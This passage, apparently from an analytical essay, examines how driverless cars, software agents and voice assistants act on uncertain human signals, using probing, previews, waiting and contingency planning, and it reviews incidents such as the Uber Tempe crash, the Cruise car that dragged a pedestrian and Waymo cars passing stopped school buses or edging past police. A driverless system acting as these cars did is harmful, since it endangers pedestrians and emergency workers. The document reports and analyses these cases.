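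A probe can frighten or endanger the person it tests. Braking in front of a driver to check whether they are paying attention is most dangerous when they aren't. Sadigh and colleagues' car braked less once it estimated that the driver was distracted, but it had to start braking to make that estimate. The driver also shares the risk of a test they haven't agreed to.

Human drivers test each other's reactions with small movements, without asking, and a self-driving car that never did so might wait forever to join a busy road. This is a good defence of probing when the car needs to make the movement anyway. One way to check is to ask whether the car would still have a reason to make the movement if it already knew how the person would react. It would if it were edging towards a lane it has to join or creeping up to a junction it has to cross. A car that brakes on an open highway only to see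 how the driver behind reacts would have no such reason, and it is hard to see why that driver should bear the risk.

A nudge can also pressure people. A driver who gives way may be happy to do so or may be afraid of a crash, and the software can't easily tell which. In one of Chakravarty and colleagues' simulated crossings, the other driver took the car's small movements as a commitment to go first and yielded. The planner counts this as a safe, efficient result, and it did avoid a deadlock, but the car had partly caused the cooperation it detected. Software can also probe by offering to give way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that sometimes reversed at a junction so that the other driver would go first, although nobody had programmed this as a signal.

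People may also mistake a small test move for a decision. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes a family of four waiting to cross a residential street. The adults waved a driverless car on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When they started to cross, it moved, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The case comes from a study of 18 hours of footage in 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). The car probably wasn't testing their reaction, but pedestrians can't tell from the first half-metre whether a car is doing that or driving off. Police may also see a creeping car as refusing to stop, as with a robotaxi that edged towards a police blockade.

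People can take even a robot's pause as an answer. In research described by Hong Kong Polytechnic University, 63 people watched videos of a humanoid robot replying to requests, and they were significantly more likely to remember a reply as a refusal if the robot had hesitated. A second group of 59 listeners showed the same tendency.

The probe can change what it is supposed to measure. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, but acknowledged that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car nudges them. Feng (2026) argues more broadly in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a car that talks to its own driver helps shape the behaviour it observes, so earlier findings about reading drivers may not carry over.

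Creeping forward can influence an officer's decision, and how much this matters depends on what information the car needs. If an undecided officer sees the car creep forward and waves it through, the car has permission, and the officer's earlier intention no longer matters. If the officer steps out of the way in alarm, the path is clear but the car does not have permission. Software that treats an empty path as a favourable reaction would make the car drive on in both cases.

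### When a small, slow movement is enough protection

Designers can answer many of these objections by making probes bounded, slow and easy to see. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) gives a technical model for bounding them, though it doesn't deal with people. Its planner explores only within a fixed budget and under a safety guarantee. For the car, this might mean moving at most half a metre at less than walking pace, with the brakes ready and nobody in front.

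A robot must also be able to stop partway. In *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019), a robot arm passes an object to a person's left or right hand. It can hesitate, change direction mid-reach, or abandon the movement if the person walks away.

These limits work when the car starts from rest, the officer is watching and the space ahead is empty. They protect people much less at highway speed, where even a slight swerve can make another driver react violently. They also fail if the car can't return to where it began. With an ambulance close behind, a car that has crept over the stop line can't reverse, so it may block the junction if the officer meant "stop". An officer who is looking the other way won't react, and the car must not mistake this for consent.

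### Dry runs, previews and first items

Software agents can often probe without doing anything that needs undoing. A dry run shows what a command would do without changing anything. For example, Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of code, can list the files that a clean-up would delete without deleting them. The agent can use the list to check the command's consequences, but it can learn what the user wants from this probe only if the user sees the list and can react.

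An agent that isn't sure which photographs a user means by "the blurry ones" can preview its selection before moving any. It will learn more from the user's reaction to borderline cases than to obvious ones. If the user accepts a slightly soft portrait, the agent learns how little blur is enough to count. It wouldn't learn this from hopelessly blurred pictures, because they fit every reading of the request.

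The agent can also act on one item first. Suppose it has paused its deletion script after "wait, not that one", and can't tell whether the user meant the file it just moved to the trash or the next one on the list. It can restore the last file and tell the user. A user who meant the next file will probably say so, and restoring the file does no harm under either reading. But the agent has to be able to undo that first action. Emailing one customer by mistake is better than emailing a thousand, but the agent still can't take the email back.

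Previews can also go out of date. If another program adds files to the folder after the agent shows its list, the command may delete files the user never saw. The agent can avoid this by deleting only the listed files instead of running the search again.

The main weakness of software probes is that users often don't react. An officer can hardly ignore a moving car, but a user may have left the room. Suppose an agent is 70% sure it has read the user's signal correctly, and it shows a preview of what it plans to do. If a user who sees a wrong preview objects within ten seconds 60% of the time, and never objects to a correct one, ten seconds of silence raises the agent's confidence only to 85%. That is enough for moving files to a recoverable folder. It is not enough for deleting them permanently if deleting the wrong files would be ten times as harmful as leaving the right ones in place, because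 the agent would then need to be 91% sure.

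## Waiting for the signal to become clearer

Waiting, unlike stopping by default, makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. For example, a traffic officer's half-raised arm may sweep towards the officer's chest a second later, and a driverless car that keeps watching will see this without having to ask or move. An agent that waits needs a rule for what evidence would make it act and when to stop waiting.

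### When a longer look is worth the delay

Suppose the car at the junction watches the officer for two more seconds before choosing whether to go or hold, and its reading is then right eight times in ten. As with creeping forward, that isn't accurate enough to change the choice, since a reading of "come" raises the probability that the officer meant "come" only to 0.903, just below the threshold of 0.909. The ten-second hold starts only after the extra look, so if the officer meant "come", the car wastes twelve seconds. Its expected loss is therefore 8.4, compared with 7 for holding at once.

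If the car's reading after the two-second look is right nine times in ten, the car goes when it reads the signal as "come". The expected loss is then 5.1, made up of 1.4 for the delay, 0.7 for the chance of holding when the officer meant "come", and 3 for the chance of going when the officer meant "stop". Looking has a lower expected loss than holding at once if the reading is right more than about 85% of the time.

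| What the car does | "Come" after favourable readings | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at once | – | 7 |
| Looks once, right 8 times in 10 | 0.903 | 8.4 |
| Looks once, right 9 times in 10 | 0.955 | 5.1 |
| Looks up to twice, right 8 times in 10 each time | 0.974 | 6.2 |

The last row shows that a look that is worthless by itself can be worth taking as the first of two. The car looks again only if the first reading is favourable, and goes only if both are. Software that considers one look at a time would reject the first and never reach the second. Protos, the medical adviser, could make the opposite mistake by reasoning for too long.

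A second look helps most when its errors are independent of the first look's. If a lorry hides the officer's forearm, the second reading will probably be wrong for the same reason as the first, so two more seconds of the same view will add little.

With the ambulance behind the car, even the more accurate look has an expected loss of 45, compared with 30 for going at once.

### Keeping more than one plan open

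A moving car can sometimes wait for a clearer signal without losing any time. Suppose it is 43 metres from the stop line and travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. With moderate braking (3 metres per second squared) it needs about 21 metres to stop, so it can keep its speed and watch the officer for two seconds. If the gesture has become a clear "come" by then, the car drives on; otherwise it brakes and stops at the line.

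A vehicle with a contingency plan follows one path that stays safe under every reading of the signal, and has a separate continuation ready for each. It also estimates when the signal will become clear, unlike the car that sets off before it knows whether to turn left.

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, worked this out for a car that meets a pedestrian in the middle of the road. The pedestrian may carry on to the right or turn back to the left. The car chooses the set of paths with the lowest value of

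Σ_θ b(θ) × J(r_θ, h_θ)

Here θ is a possible intention and b(θ) is its probability. If the pedestrian has that intention, the car follows path r_θ, the pedestrian follows path h_θ, and J is the resulting cost to the car. Each path r_θ must avoid a collision if the pedestrian has intention θ. All the car's paths must be identical until the branching time, when the planner predicts the pedestrian's intention will be clear. The researchers call this a game because the pedestrian also reacts to the car.

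The car's behavior depends heavily on the branching time. If the planner assumes the intention will be clear immediately, it has a separate path for each intention from the start and must commit to one before the intention is actually clear. If it assumes the intention will never become clear, a single path must suit both intentions throughout, and the car brakes hard because both sides of the road look blocked. With a branching time between these extremes, the car slows gently and stays ready to pass on either side.

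To estimate the branching time, the planner simulates the pedestrian acting on each possible intention. It calculates how the probabilities it assigns to those intentions would change with every fifth of a second of observation, and picks the earliest time by which one intention would be nearly certain in every simulation.

Peters and colleagues tested the method in simulated six-second encounters, with 70 starting positions for the pedestrian and 70 for a driver the car was to overtake on a highway. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, each of which failed in fewer than 1% of runs. Contingency planning also produced more efficient driving than planning that assumed the uncertainty would last.

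At least part of that gain came from estimating the branching time, since a version that always assumed it would be certain after one step did worse. The robot-arm software of Javdani and colleagues makes the same one-step assumption. A version that knew the true branching time from hindsight did better still, so a more accurate estimate of how long doubt will last improves performance. The people in these tests were simulated, behaved roughly as the planner's model predicted, and never changed their minds.

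People's intentions may also become clear at different times. A cyclist might commit to crossing while a pedestrian beside them still hesitates. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gave each person a separate branching time. In 100 simulated encounters between three road users, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. It also cut the average computing time per plan from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, because the software solved the cases in parallel. A car at 40 kilometres an hour still travels about five metres in 0.46 seconds.

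### How a voice assistant decides that someone has finished

Spoken conversation offers far more evidence about waiting, because the same decision comes up at every pause. When a caller falls silent, a voice assistant has to decide whether they have finished or are only looking for a word. It talks over them if it answers too early and slows the conversation if it waits too long.

People can take turns in conversation with gaps of only a few hundred milliseconds. This is possible because much of the evidence that a turn is ending comes before the silence, in the speaker's grammar, intonation, gaze and drawn-out last syllable.

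Many assistants use a cruder method. A program called a voice activity detector labels each moment as speech or silence, and the assistant replies once the silence has lasted for a set time. OpenAI's speech service lets developers adjust that time (*Everything Counts*, 2025).

*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay this method causes. It used six Turkish video calls, in which speakers finished a turn 578 times and paused but then went on talking 633 times. Half of these pauses lasted longer than half a second. To interrupt no more than 10% of all the pauses, an assistant that always waits for the same length of silence would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn, several times as long as a person would.

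Some newer assistants therefore add a second test. After a short silence, a language model estimates from the words so far whether the speaker has finished. If its score is high enough, the assistant replies. Otherwise it waits until a longer time limit runs out, then replies anyway. In the Turkish calls this saved only about 0.09 seconds on average. Turkish puts the verb last, so a complete clause looks finished even when the speaker is about to add another, and a model given only the words can't distinguish the two cases. Adding the timing of the speaker's earlier phrases made the predictions more accurate.

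The developer still has to decide how much interruption to accept. For speakers who were not in the model's training data, the average delay was 1.29 seconds if the assistant could interrupt at 10% of pauses, 1.06 seconds at 15% and 0.87 seconds at 20%. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026) counts any reply more than 50 milliseconds early as a false alarm but sets no limit on lateness, on the grounds that interrupting does more harm than a modest delay. Like the losses of 100 and 10 in the roadside example, that weighting is a judgment, and it won't suit every conversation.

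### Fast models and patient models

Full-duplex speech models listen while they talk, so they can reconsider at any moment. In *An LLM Is All You Need*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model they built that chooses what to do every 80 milliseconds. When silent, it either stays silent or starts to speak. When speaking, it produces the next piece of a word, pauses or gives up its turn. It has no separate program to detect the end of a turn.

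Agents that listen continuously still face a conflict between speed and patience. *IndicFDB* (Roy, Banga and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice agents on conversations in ten languages spoken in India. The test of patience used clips in which one person talked for at least eight seconds and paused at least once for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

| Voice agent | Clips in which it didn't take over | Average delay before replying |
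|---|---|---|
| GPT Live (ten languages) | 24–74% | 0.07–0.28 seconds |
| PersonaPlex (English only) | 90% | 0.36 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Live (ten languages) | 100% | 1.13–1.40 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (nine languages) | over 99% | 1.75–2.20 seconds |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 (three languages) | over 99% | 2.46–2.56 seconds |

People in the same recordings replied after 0.25 to 0.32 seconds on average. These averages are low partly because Roy and colleagues kept only exchanges with gaps of up to half a second. Even so, no agent came close to human speed while also waiting through nearly all the pauses.

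A quick agent suits a caller giving short commands, but a slower one is better for a caller who pauses mid-turn, such as someone reading out a card number. In Indian English, GPT Live replied about 1.06 seconds sooner than Gemini 3.8 Live but interrupted in 36% of the clips with pauses. If every turn contained such a pause, the slower agent would be better if an interruption was at least as bad as three seconds of extra silence. If only one turn in five did, an interruption would have to be as bad as about fifteen seconds.

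The agents in the table differ in many ways, so a comparison within one model gives cleaner evidence. *D2* (2026) varied how much sound a model took in before each decision. With 80-millisecond slices, the model waited through 21% of pauses and replied after 0.52 seconds. With 1,040-millisecond slices, it waited through 62% and replied after 1.38 seconds. Going from 80 to 320 milliseconds added about 0.2 seconds of delay but raised the share of pauses it waited through only to 26%, while 640 milliseconds raised it to 55%. As with the two-second look at the officer, extra waiting may gain almost nothing until it is long enough to change the decision.

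A wrong guess also does less damage if the agent backs off quickly. *SPEARBench* (2026) found that GPT-realtime-2 interrupted 23.6% of dialogues even though it used the meaning of the words to judge when a turn had ended. But the interruptions lasted only 0.43 seconds on average.

Patient models can also wait too long. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen speech models, four of them commercial. The commercial models stayed silent in 89% to nearly 100% of cases when it was still the user's turn, but when it was the model's turn, they began a proper reply within the expected time in only 28–41% of cases. Across all fourteen models, the success rate was 61% where the conversation called for a delayed reply and 8% where it called for an immediate one. The models seem to have a habitual delay that changes little with the conversation, much like a planner with a fixed branching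 time.

### Telling "mm-hm" from an interruption

The opposite problem arises while the assistant is talking. A caller who says "right" may want to interrupt, or may only be showing that they are listening, which linguists call a backchannel. The assistant should stop for an interruption and keep talking through a backchannel, but the two can sound the same for the first few tenths of a second.

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems by playing recorded speech to them while they were talking. The recordings included interruptions, backchannels such as "right", remarks to someone else in the room, and background speech. The last two should not stop an assistant.

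OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime stopped talking about 0.2 seconds after the caller began to speak, whether the caller was interrupting or giving a backchannel such as "mm-hm". That was almost certainly too soon to distinguish the two. Stopping worked well for interruptions, and the model went on to answer 78% of them. It resumed what it had been saying after 70% of backchannels, but it also answered 91% of remarks meant for someone else.

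Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova Sonic, by contrast, carried on after 93% and 98% of backchannels, but also talked through 55% and 71% of genuine interruptions. All these systems date from 2024 or early 2025 and have since been replaced. The later open model *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) resumed after 93% of backchannels. Dong, Tan and colleagues found that the four commercial models they tested always stopped when a user interrupted, but took 1.6 to 2.4 seconds to do so. The models kept talking when they should have in only 57–73% of cases.

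Stopping at once is a reasonable strategy if the assistant can resume smoothly. Falling silent is easy to undo, and it lets the caller be heard while the assistant works out what they want. But the older GPT-4o model took an average of 1.3 seconds to start speaking again after a backchannel such as "mm-hm", which caused a noticeable pause in the conversation.

An assistant can decide to stop before it decides what to say next. If a caller says "wait, I want to change the date", the first two words are enough to justify stopping, but the answer depends on the rest. *HiThink Turn* (2026) compared a system that reacted only when the caller had finished with one that could also react as soon as it recognised an interruption. Reacting early cut the average delay from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds and raised the success rate from 89% to 98%. Both systems used the same underlying model and predictions, so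 the extra two seconds of listening were not needed for the decision to stop.

Even a correctly recognised backchannel can carry information. A listener's "yes, yes" may mean they have understood and would like the short version. When the models that Dong, Tan and colleagues tested in live conversation rightly kept talking, they shortened their answer in only 4.5% of the cases that called for it overall.

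### The one-second wait in Tempe

Waiting for a clearer signal can cause deaths as well as annoying delays. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

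| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Switched to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Switched to "bicycle" in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began to hold back braking |
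| 0.2 | Stopped holding back, sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Uber had built in the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and work out another path, or the human operator would take over. But the software didn't warn the operator when the wait began. She was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a video, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

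The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. It accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre could be technically reasonable, since software under development makes mistakes. It objected to combining that delay with other limits on emergency braking. If full permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the one-second delay, the software would not brake hard even to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car.

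The harm from a one-second delay depends on when it occurs. Horvitz and Seiver point out that when losses don't grow steadily, an agent has to consider how long the dangerous process has been under way. A one-second check with 5.6 seconds remaining would have left the car time to stop. The actual check began with 1.2 seconds remaining and used up most of that time, while the car travelled about 19 metres.

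The braking was ineffective partly because of the wait and partly because Uber had limited how quickly braking could build up. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the software's permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced this to about 28 if the full force had come on at once, but only to about 56 under the build-up limit. Removing the wait alone would therefore have made little difference, and after the crash Uber raised the build-up limit as well.

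The software had also failed to use the time before the emergency to determine that the woman was walking across the road. It observed her for more than four seconds, but whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Waiting helps only if the agent combines new observations with earlier ones. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, later software that kept this record and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her.

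Waiting is a poor way to guard against false alarms when the chance to act may pass in the meantime. Suppose 99 out of 100 of a car's emergency alarms are false, a needless hard stop causes 1 unit of harm, and hitting someone causes 1,000. Braking at once has an expected harm of about 1, while waiting until it is too late to brake has an expected harm of 10. Waiting would be better only if fewer than about one alarm in a thousand were real, and software that unreliable should probably not be on the road.

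Uber later removed the wait and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, down from 72, so that result doesn't show how often the software would have braked needlessly at the old speed.

The car could also have checked the hazard while slowing down. The software repeatedly changed its classification of the object, which was a sign of uncertainty, and moderate braking would have been safe whether or not the object was about to enter the lane. If the car had braked at 3 metres per second squared from the moment the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, it would have reached her at about 36 kilometres an hour, and she would have had an extra 0.7 seconds to get clear. If the alarm had been false, one second of this braking would have slowed the car by 11 kilometres an hour.

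## When stopping protects people and when it harms them

Earlier braking would have helped in Tempe, and a stationary driverless car rarely hits anyone. But stopping whenever the car is in doubt can also harm people, because a stopped car takes up road that others may urgently need.

Stopping protects people best when the danger is ahead and will stay there. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Slowing down isn't enough there because the car still ends up in the water. Stopping protects people much less when the car is blocking something behind it, such as a fire engine.

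### What counts as a minimal risk condition

A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering body whose terms many regulators use, defines this in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has gone wrong, the car may stop in its lane, leave the traffic before stopping, or return to its depot.

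Regulators have worded this differently. California's 2018 regulations required a "low-risk operating condition" and didn't mention stopping. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties, given the traffic. A car that stops in front of an ambulance is stable, stationary and unlikely to crash, so it arguably meets SAE's definition. It is harder to argue that it meets Germany's, because the patient in the ambulance is a third party.

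"Minimal" risk also means, at best, the lowest risk among the options that the car recognises and can still carry out. A car with a failed steering motor may have no option except to stop where it is, even on a level crossing.

A car that waits at the line for an officer's signal is following a conservative default. It isn't in a minimal risk condition, because it hasn't given up its trip. The case for waiting weakens if the delay turns out to be long.

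### An officer hidden from view

An AI agent has strong reason to stay still when an officer has just ordered it to. The collision behind Waymo's November 2026 recall happened after a car lost sight of an officer it was obeying. Waymo's summary, as Claims Journal reports it, leaves out what blocked the car's view and for how long. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6 and filed the recall with NHTSA on November 19.

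The recall covers the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026) mentions a report that put the number at 3,871. Waymo gave the lower figure in a July filing about construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so it is probably out of date.

A crash in Austin in May 2026 illustrates how a car can go wrong at a junction where police are directing traffic, although it may not be the crash that led to the recall. According to Waymo's description, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the Waymo car stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove into the junction. An officer had directed another car to enter from the side. The Waymo car slowed to yield and the two collided, with no reported injuries. The description doesn't mention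 an officer waving the Waymo car on. If none did, the car treated a gap in traffic as permission to go, which is reasonable at an ordinary stop sign but wrong where an officer decides who goes.

Hogan asks what happens if a car loses sight of the officer directing traffic. Software that responds only to what it currently detects will drop an instruction to stop as soon as a bus passes in front of the officer. Most human drivers would stay put because they know the officer is still there and hasn't released them. But an officer can change a signal while out of sight, so the car also needs to estimate how quickly an instruction goes out of date.

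Suppose the officer in the roadside example alternates between "stop" and "come", switching at unpredictable moments about every 30 seconds on average. The car reads a signal with certainty, and then a lorry blocks its view. The probability that the same signal still holds *t* seconds later is

P(*t*) = ½ × (1 + e^(−*t*/15))

This starts at 1 and falls towards one half. The car should go only if the probability that the signal means "come" is above 0.91 on the ordinary road, or above one third with the ambulance behind it.

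| Last signal the car saw | No ambulance | Ambulance behind |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Hold until new evidence arrives | Hold for about 16 seconds, then go |
| "Come" | Go only within about 3 seconds | Go |

On the ordinary road, then, the car should stop relying on a remembered "come" almost at once. It should keep obeying a remembered "stop" however long the lorry stays, because the probability of "come" can't rise above 50% unless the car learns something new. A single time limit for every remembered signal would be wrong for at least one of these two.

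The ambulance column uses a loss of 100 for a wrong move. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would be 0.83, and the car should hold until it could see the officer again. It could also watch the cars beside it. If they start to move and the officer doesn't shout at any of them, the officer has probably changed the signal for that lane.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On November 6, 2026, the day Waymo finished the software update, one of its cars encountered a different kind of police signal. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway south of San Francisco so that crews could clear debris. According to Hogan, patrol cars in a traffic break like this weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights flashing, and drivers are supposed to stay behind them.

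In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter reports that the Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo car returned to its place in the stopped traffic. Rivers adds that the Waymo car had driven briefly onto the shoulder.

The message was clear even without a hand gesture from an officer. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before he encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The other drivers on I-280 had also stopped, which was good evidence of what the police wanted. Staying put would have protected anyone clearing debris ahead, and it would have delayed the passengers no more than everyone else.

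The car's hesitation is harder to judge. It might have reflected uncertainty, and it gave the officers time to react. But they had to improvise a manoeuvre with their own vehicles, and the highway patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. If the car was testing whether it could pass, the test required a response from officers who were busy protecting a road crew.

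Five days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The day before the traffic break, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) mentioned both incidents but based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on repeated entries into construction zones, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

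Those entries mostly involve a different problem from misreading a person, because construction closures are usually marked by cones, signs and barriers. In the July filing, Waymo attributed such entries to cars failing to recognise a construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In November it reported eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries.

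MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to both of Waymo's state permits, one for carrying passengers and one for driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

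Keeping a whole fleet off freeways is a conservative default that works by doing less. The cars still carry passengers, but on slower roads. Trips take longer, but the fleet avoids the risks of freeway driving without leaving a stationary car in anyone's way.

### Cars that stop in the way

In April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked rubbish lorry. A driverless car run by Cruise, coming the other way, stopped and stayed where it was. The fire engine got through only after the lorry's driver ran back and moved the lorry. Marshall (2022) reported this in *An Autonomous Car Blocked a Fire Truck Responding to an Emergency*. Cruise said that its car had correctly yielded and that the fire engine could move on after about 25 seconds.

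Drivers should normally stop for a fire engine, as Cruise said, but they do so to let it pass, and here it could pass only if the car reversed. Software that stores a default response without the reason for it can fail in this way.

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. These included both unwanted stops and failures to stop soon enough. In January, for example, a Cruise car kept moving towards hoses at a fire until firefighters broke its front window.

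The harm from a blocked road is often hard to establish. In August 2023 the fire department complained that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise replied that its video showed a clear lane beside the cars. Even if the ambulance was delayed, it would be hard to tell whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

Stopped self-driving cars can also delay ordinary traffic. In May 2026 a woman posted a video of two Waymo cars that wouldn't move at a traffic light. She sat through ten green lights and then called the emergency services, and the cars held her up for 50 minutes, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. This is one driver's account, and it doesn't establish why the cars had stopped. Self-driving cars can stall for several reasons, including waiting for an answer from remote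 staff.

The roadside calculation shows how a sensible default could produce a stop like this. The expected loss is 7 for a ten-second hold and 30 for going, so the car holds. If nothing has changed ten seconds later, the comparison has the same result and the car holds again. After 50 minutes the expected loss from delay has reached 2,100, although each decision to hold looked better than going.

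A car can wait too long if it assumes that each hold will make the officer's signal clear. If it expects the signal to stay unclear, it should compare going now with the whole delay ahead. Going is better if that delay would be longer than about 43 seconds. An action that doesn't require guessing, such as asking for help or turning round, is better still at that point. A default of stopping therefore needs a set action for when the wait runs too long, just as a question does.

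### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Moving the car out of the way before it stops for good is an obvious remedy, but it can harm people. Cruise had built this maneuver into its cars, and on October 2, 2023, the maneuver seriously injured a woman who was already hurt.

That evening a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran into her, then stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour before stopping again.

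Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor side impact, but after a frontal one it should have stayed where it was. A camera on the car's left side had captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't keep tracking her.

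Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Not knowing where the woman had gone would have been reason enough for the driver to stay still, even without classifying the impact correctly.

Suppose that, after a collision, moving a car with a person under it is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane for another minute. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. The chance is much higher than that once the software has lost track of a pedestrian it was about to hit. A designer who thinks about typical crashes may reasonably favour clearing the road, because most collisions don't leave anybody under a car.

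California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after such a crash. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The collision and the blocked fire engine suggest opposite design changes. If designers make cars readier to clear the road, the cars will sometimes move when they should stay still. Waymo had this problem with school buses, which other drivers may not pass while the red lights are flashing. Its cars stopped for the buses but sometimes set off again before the lights went out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

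The cause was a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to the filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car yielding to a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. But the bus had stopped to let children cross. The car correctly identified the bus as a priority vehicle and then responded to it in the wrong way.

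NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 after many more reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, most of these violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the software update meant to prevent them.

A rule about priority vehicles probably has to take into account what the vehicle's driver is trying to do. Other drivers have to make room for a fire engine with its siren on, but stay where they are for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Both vehicles have flashing lights, and a car that responds to them in the same way will sometimes respond wrongly to one of them.

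### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also come to a halt because its planning method makes every movement look dangerous. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this in *Unfreezing the Robot* as the freezing robot problem. They were studying robots that move through crowds, and the trouble arises as follows:

1. The robot predicts where each person will walk, treating everyone as if they would ignore the robot and one another.
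2. The further ahead it looks, the less certain the predictions are, so the area each person might occupy grows.
3. In a dense crowd, these areas soon cover all the space ahead.
4. The robot finds no path that is safe enough, so it stops or makes a pointless detour.

Many researchers had tried to solve this by predicting people's paths more precisely. Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction wouldn't be enough. When four people walk side by side towards a robot and fill a corridor, the robot won't find a gap even if it knows each person's intended path exactly. In real life, people in that position turn their shoulders or drop back to let each other through.

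Their method therefore predicts everyone's paths together, including the robot's own:

p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f) × Πᵢ p(fᵢ | z)

Here f_R is the robot's path, f stands for the paths of all the people, and z is what the robot has observed so far. Each p(fᵢ | z) is the probability of walker i's path if that walker were alone, and the robot counts as a walker. The term ψ is close to 0 for any combination of paths in which two walkers nearly collide and close to 1 if they keep well apart. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own path in it.

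Suppose two people are approaching side by side and the robot can pass between them only if both shift slightly. Taken alone, each has a 30% chance of shifting, so the chance that both do is 9%. If the robot heads into the gap, and ψ is 0.01 when neither shifts, 0.05 when only one does and 1 when both do, the chance that both shift rises to 78%.

The robot can now move, but nearly all of that increase comes from assuming that people will cooperate. If the two people are looking at their phones, the true figure may still be close to 9%. A planner that expects cooperation needs to check whether people have noticed the robot, and to leave room to stop if they don't make way.

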